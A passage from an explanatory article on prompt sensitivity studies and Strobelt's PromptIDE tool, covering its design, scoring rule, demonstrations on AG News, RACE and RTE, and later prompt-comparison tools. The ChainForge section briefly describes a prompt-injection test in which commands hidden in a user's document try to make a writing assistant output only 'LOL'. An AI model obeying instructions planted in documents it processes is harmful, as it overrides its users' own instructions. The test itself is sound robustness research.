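Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when a program compared the probabilities of the answer choices, much as the T0 group had done. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The rigid scoring had marked many correct answers wrong because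 of their form.

Average scores can stay stable while individual answers change. When people checked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 52% did. The scoring explains much of the variation that Hua and colleagues studied, but a user may still get a different answer after rewording a question.

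Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that typing errors reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and measured the drop in accuracy under the most harmful change of each type. Typos and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Claude's accuracy by only 0.4 points and that of the six open models by at most 1.2, but GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. A single type of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. Each test ran only once, so some of the variation may be random.

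*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also reports that paraphrasing had little effect, this time on choices without a correct answer. In one case, rain is falling on an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat, and the model has to choose which to protect. Rewriting 262 such prompts produced no statistically reliable change in how often four current models put the living subject first.

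In all three studies, language models wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues note that this may make questions easier by standardizing the language. P3's templates, written by people who were asked to vary them, are a harder test, and Sadrieh and Štefánik still found large gaps with them in 2026. However, they tested small models, and their main measure was word overlap, which can penalize a correct answer for its wording.

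## PromptIDE, Strobelt's visual tool for testing prompts, 2022 onward

PromptIDE is a web tool for writing many versions of a prompt and comparing how well a language model does with each. It is Strobelt's clearest documented contribution to the work on prompting. He wrote the paper on it with Albert Webson, Victor Sanh, Benjamin Hoover, Johanna Beyer, Hanspeter Pfister and Alexander Rush. They put the paper online in August 2022, presented it at the IEEE VIS visualization conference in October, and published the journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics* in 2023. xAI's *Announcing PromptIDE* (2023) describes a separate product, a code editor for prompting the company's Grok-1 model.

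PromptIDE relies heavily on BigScience's work. Users write prompts as Jinja templates, as in PromptSource, so Strobelt and colleagues could reuse PromptSource's code for reading them. They decided against inventing a language because they would have had to explain and maintain it. They chose Jinja over Python because a public tool that accepts Python could let attackers run malicious code on the server. A read-only panel shows the PromptSource templates for the chosen dataset, and users can copy these as a starting point. The prototype ran the 3-billion-parameter version of T0, but the design allows for other models.

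PromptIDE was meant for people who know their subject but don't train models, such as the journalist looking for citations of a precedent. Strobelt and his coauthors worked out what these users would need by talking with the language researchers on their team.

### From many wordings to one prompt

PromptIDE looks like a notebook with four sections that fold open and shut. The work has five steps:

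1. Browse. The user picks a public dataset or uploads a file and reads through some examples.
2. Vary. The user writes a template with up to three variables and lists alternative wordings for each. PromptIDE tries every combination on up to 20 examples. Each combination has a card showing how many answers were correct, and the best cards move to the top.
3. Refine. The user edits one promising prompt and reruns it on a small batch. A bar chart for each example compares the probabilities of the answer choices, so the user can see whether a wrong answer was nearly a tie.
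4. Test. PromptIDE runs the prompt on a larger sample, such as 100 examples. It then shows the share of correct answers, a table of which answers the model confused, and the tokens that most often ranked among the model's top five.
5. Export. The user collects good prompts in a "shopping cart" and saves them to a file, which a script can run with the model on new data.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a user wants to sort news articles by topic and tries three opening phrases, four ways of asking the question and two endings, one of which lists the possible topics. On 20 examples that makes:

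$$3 \times 4 \times 2 \times 20 = 480 \text{ queries}$$

The model has to score every answer choice for each query. A fourth variable with three wordings would raise the total to 1,440, which is one reason for the limit of three variables.

PromptIDE therefore runs all 24 wordings on the first example, then all 24 on the second, and updates the cards as it goes. After five examples it has used only 120 queries, and the user can stop if some wordings are clearly failing. The user may also notice that all the examples so far have the same label, so a prompt that always produces that answer would look perfect. The larger test doesn't let the user stop early, because it is meant to measure performance on a broader sample.

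In the position paper *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Explaining (Large) NLP Models*, Brath, Keim, Strobelt and colleagues (2023) noted that large models were very expensive to run even when developers had released the weights, as with T0. They asked how interactive tools could reduce the number of requests while still letting people learn what a model does. Early stopping is a simple way to do that.

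### Scoring the answers

PromptIDE ranks answer choices by the average log-probability of their tokens. If answer $a$ has $l_a$ tokens and $p_a^i$ is the probability of its $i$-th token, then:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{l_a} \sum_{i=1}^{l_a} \log p_a^i$$

The T0 group used the sum without dividing by length. The choice of rule can change the model's answer, as in this invented case:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sum | Average |
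|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 0.3, 0.8, 0.8 | −1.65 | −0.55 |
| Business | 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.39 |

The higher score wins, so averaging picks "Science and technology" and summing picks "Business". Averaging removes the automatic penalty for long answers, but it can favour stock phrases. The word "technology" is easy to predict after "Science and", which raises the average without making the topic any more likely to be right. The two rules always agree when every answer is a single token, such as a letter. Otherwise, accuracies from PromptIDE and the T0 paper are not strictly comparable, even for the same model and prompt.

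### Trying it on news, exam questions and inference

Strobelt and colleagues demonstrated the tool on three standard datasets. The first was AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Their prompt often failed on the last category, for which they had used the answer "Technology". The list of top-five tokens showed that the model produced "Science" for these articles more often than "Technology". When they changed the answer choice to "Science" and reran the larger test, performance rose substantially. Some errors occurred because the right category was unclear even to a person.

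The second dataset, RACE, has multiple-choice reading questions from English exams. The authors tried presenting the options after "Possible answers:", after "Choose between A, B, C and D:" or with no introduction. The request to choose did consistently worse than the other two. Adding an instruction at the start mostly made no difference, and some polite, complete instructions lowered performance.

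On 100 RACE questions, the model also tended to predict certain letters. It often produced "E", which was not an option, and "C" was always its second most common prediction when another letter was correct. BigScience had published what went into T0's training, so Strobelt and his co-authors could look for a cause. They found that the multiple-choice questions in the training datasets had between three and eight options. A, B and C would therefore have appeared more often than later letters, and E would have appeared too. That doesn't explain why the model favored C over A or B, which they thought needed more investigation.

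For RTE, the inference dataset, they started with prompts from Webson's earlier study with Pavlick. Accuracy on 20 examples ranged from 50% to 70%. In most of the errors, the model failed to recognize that the second sentence followed from the first. It tended to rank "No" above "Yes" in these cases, but "yes" above "no" and "True" above "False", so even capitalizing the answer choices could affect the result. Adding "True or false?" to the end of each prompt improved all of them. Listing the answers at the beginning did not help.

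The researchers also tried misleading prompts. Asking "is this grammatically correct" worked better than proper instructions such as "does this imply that". When they removed the question marks from the template, misleading and irrelevant prompts consistently did worse than proper ones. They suggested that the model might be using the question mark as a cue. If so, this could partly explain why T0++ had scored as well with the grammar question as with a proper one in the earlier study. But T0++ was a larger model with different training data, and nobody has shown that it used the same cue.

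### How much the small tests can show

Accuracy on 20 examples is a rough estimate. For a prompt with true accuracy $p$ and a sample of $n$ examples, the standard error is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 examples and 5 with 100. The gap between 50% and 70% on RTE is four correct answers out of 20. Even if the better prompt got those four right and otherwise matched the worse one, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.125, which is weak evidence that one prompt is really better. These were also the best and worst of several prompts, so some gap was to be expected.

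The winning prompt's score tends to overstate its true accuracy, because the prompt was chosen for that score. Suppose all 24 wordings in the news example had a true accuracy of 60% and made their mistakes independently. The best score on 20 examples would still average about 80%. Real prompts share many of their mistakes, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

The larger test is a good safeguard if it uses new examples and the user runs it only once. In the AG News case, Strobelt and his co-authors used its results to change an answer choice and then tested again. If the second run used the same articles, its score would be somewhat too high. The change was still sensible, because the category covers science as well as technology.

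All this needs labelled examples, which the T0 group had refused to use for choosing prompts. Strobelt and colleagues acknowledged that their approach differed from strict zero-shot research. They wanted to find one prompt that worked for a particular job, and using whatever labels are available makes sense for that purpose. The journalist would have to label some passages, but far fewer than for fine-tuning. However, the chosen prompt's score cannot be fairly compared with T0's medians.

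There is less evidence on whether PromptIDE helps people. The paper reports feedback from two colleagues, both from the group of prompting experts, who tried the tool. It reports no controlled study comparing the tool with ordinary trial and error. The two colleagues liked the confusion table, the top-five tokens and the preview of prompt variations. One had tried to add a fourth variable and wanted the limit stated more clearly. The feedback also included complaints about red underlines that looked like error warnings and about technical text on the screen. These comments on the design are useful, but they don't show that a journalist or financial analyst could use the tool or would end up with better prompts.

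Most of the lessons Strobelt and his colleagues reported were about simplicity. Users tended to ignore the more complex charts and took to simple ones with a clever calculation behind them much faster. The list of the top five tokens caused the most common "Aha!" moment. An early version gave each answer choice its own colour, but the language researchers found this distracting, so the final version mainly uses green for the correct answer.

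Brath and colleagues came to a similar view of language-model tools in general, calling simple charts one of the "workhorses" of the field. They also argued that interactive visualization is best for open-ended exploration, where it can help people form more precise hypotheses, and that it rarely has a role in confirming them quantitatively. It seems right to read PromptIDE's results this way. The question-mark effect is an interesting lead from a small sample, and confirming it would take an ordinary experiment with many more examples.

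### Later tools for comparing prompts

PromptIDE could only handle tasks with a known set of answers, and users had to work out for themselves how to improve a prompt. Strobelt and his colleagues hoped that a later version could highlight the text that most affected the model's answer, but the methods for doing so needed too much computation to run on large models at the time.

Free-form answers soon became the more common case. *ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open-source tool that sends every combination of prompts and inputs to several models at once and collects their written responses. Users set up their own scoring. In one example, a developer tests whether text in a user's document can override a writing assistant's instructions. The developer inserts commands to output only "LOL", then counts how many responses from four models start with that word.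 Building the test and finding that GPT-4 was the most resistant took 15 minutes.

Arawjo and colleagues also studied how people used ChainForge in the lab and in their own work. Many who used it for real work were building data-processing pipelines, which the designers had not expected. In a structured task, participants with the same criteria disagreed about which prompt and model were best. PromptIDE's cards show a count of correct answers, which avoids that disagreement only because someone has already decided what counts as correct.

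In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) tested how well people write prompts without correct labels to measure accuracy against. They listed PromptIDE among the tools designed for users who have such labels. They asked 20 people to write prompts for rating the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. Participants could read the model's ratings and revise their prompts, and at the end they labelled tweets themselves as a check. After four or more rounds, only nine had improved the model's accuracy. DSPy, a program that optimizes prompts automatically, also performed poorly with the few labels available. The researchers recommended starting with at least a small labelled set. They did not test PromptIDE, but their results support showing accuracy from the start, as PromptIDE does.

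A free-form prompt can also produce a different answer each time. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) built GROVE, which merges many responses to one prompt into a graph, with shared words as common paths and differences as branches. In three online studies with 47, 44 and 40 participants, people using the graph judged more accurately which of two sets of responses was more diverse, but they did better with a plain list when finding specific differences or understanding a single set. The graph was therefore mainly useful for giving an overview, and participants said they would prefer to have both displays.

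Other tools concentrate on keeping track of prompts. *Prompt-with-Me* (Li, Sergeyuk and Izadi, 2025) presents an add-on for programming software that stores a developer's prompts, corrects their language and suggests a template when two are very similar. Eleven developers gave it an average usability score of 73 out of 100. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) reviewed existing tools and found good support for comparing two versions of a prompt, but none for viewing three or more prompts side by side. PromptIDE's cards had come close to offering this in 2022. The review also found no tool that helped developers recall why they had written a prompt as they did.

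Researchers still cite PromptIDE. *DeepVIS* (2025), for example, describes it as a tool for building and comparing prompts for text classification, which is a fair summary of what it could do. It is unclear whether anyone can still use it. Strobelt and his colleagues promised to release the source code once a journal accepted their paper. The paper's conclusion calls the system open source, but the link there goes to the demo. As of 2026, their Harvard project page still gives the demo's address but has no link to the code.

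### Strobelt's move from prompts to checks

Strobelt took a different approach to unreliable models in his later work at IBM. He and Nathan Fulton, a specialist in mathematical proofs that machines will behave as intended, lead Mellea, a library for writing programs that use language models. In an interview with IBM Research, Strobelt said that "LLMs need a failure mode" and that developers immediately see the appeal of replacing prompts with code.

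Mellea's basic pattern is to give the model an instruction, check the response against a list of requirements and ask for a repair if it fails. The email in Strobelt's example is an invitation to an office party, and it has to be engaging and no longer than 100 words. A program can count the words, but whether the email is engaging is a matter of judgement, so that check may be unreliable too.

PromptIDE helps users find a prompt that works on most of a sample, but knowing that a prompt is 90% accurate doesn't show them which answers will be wrong. Fulton said in the same interview that a 10% failure rate is unacceptable if nobody knows where the failures will be. Checking each response during use can catch some failures, but it requires extra calls to the model. Strobelt argued that small models are cheap enough to make these checks worthwhile, and that splitting a long prompt into smaller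 instructions makes a small model sufficient.

By 2026 the Mellea library was at version 0.9.0 and had an open-source licence, according to its package page (Mellea, 2026). IBM presents it as part of a wider programme called generative computing. *Generative Computing and the Future of AI Software Development*, the abstract of a 2026 ICML talk, contrasts this approach with steering one large model through hand-written prompts.

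Strobelt still studies how models reach their decisions, among other questions, according to *Found his calling* (Möbius, 2026), an interview for his former university, TU Dresden. But the problem he described in most detail was how to write programs around a model so that chance plays less of a part and people can verify the result. He was also working with the Charité hospital in Berlin on preliminary studies of how to automatically extract information from doctors' notes on cancer treatment.
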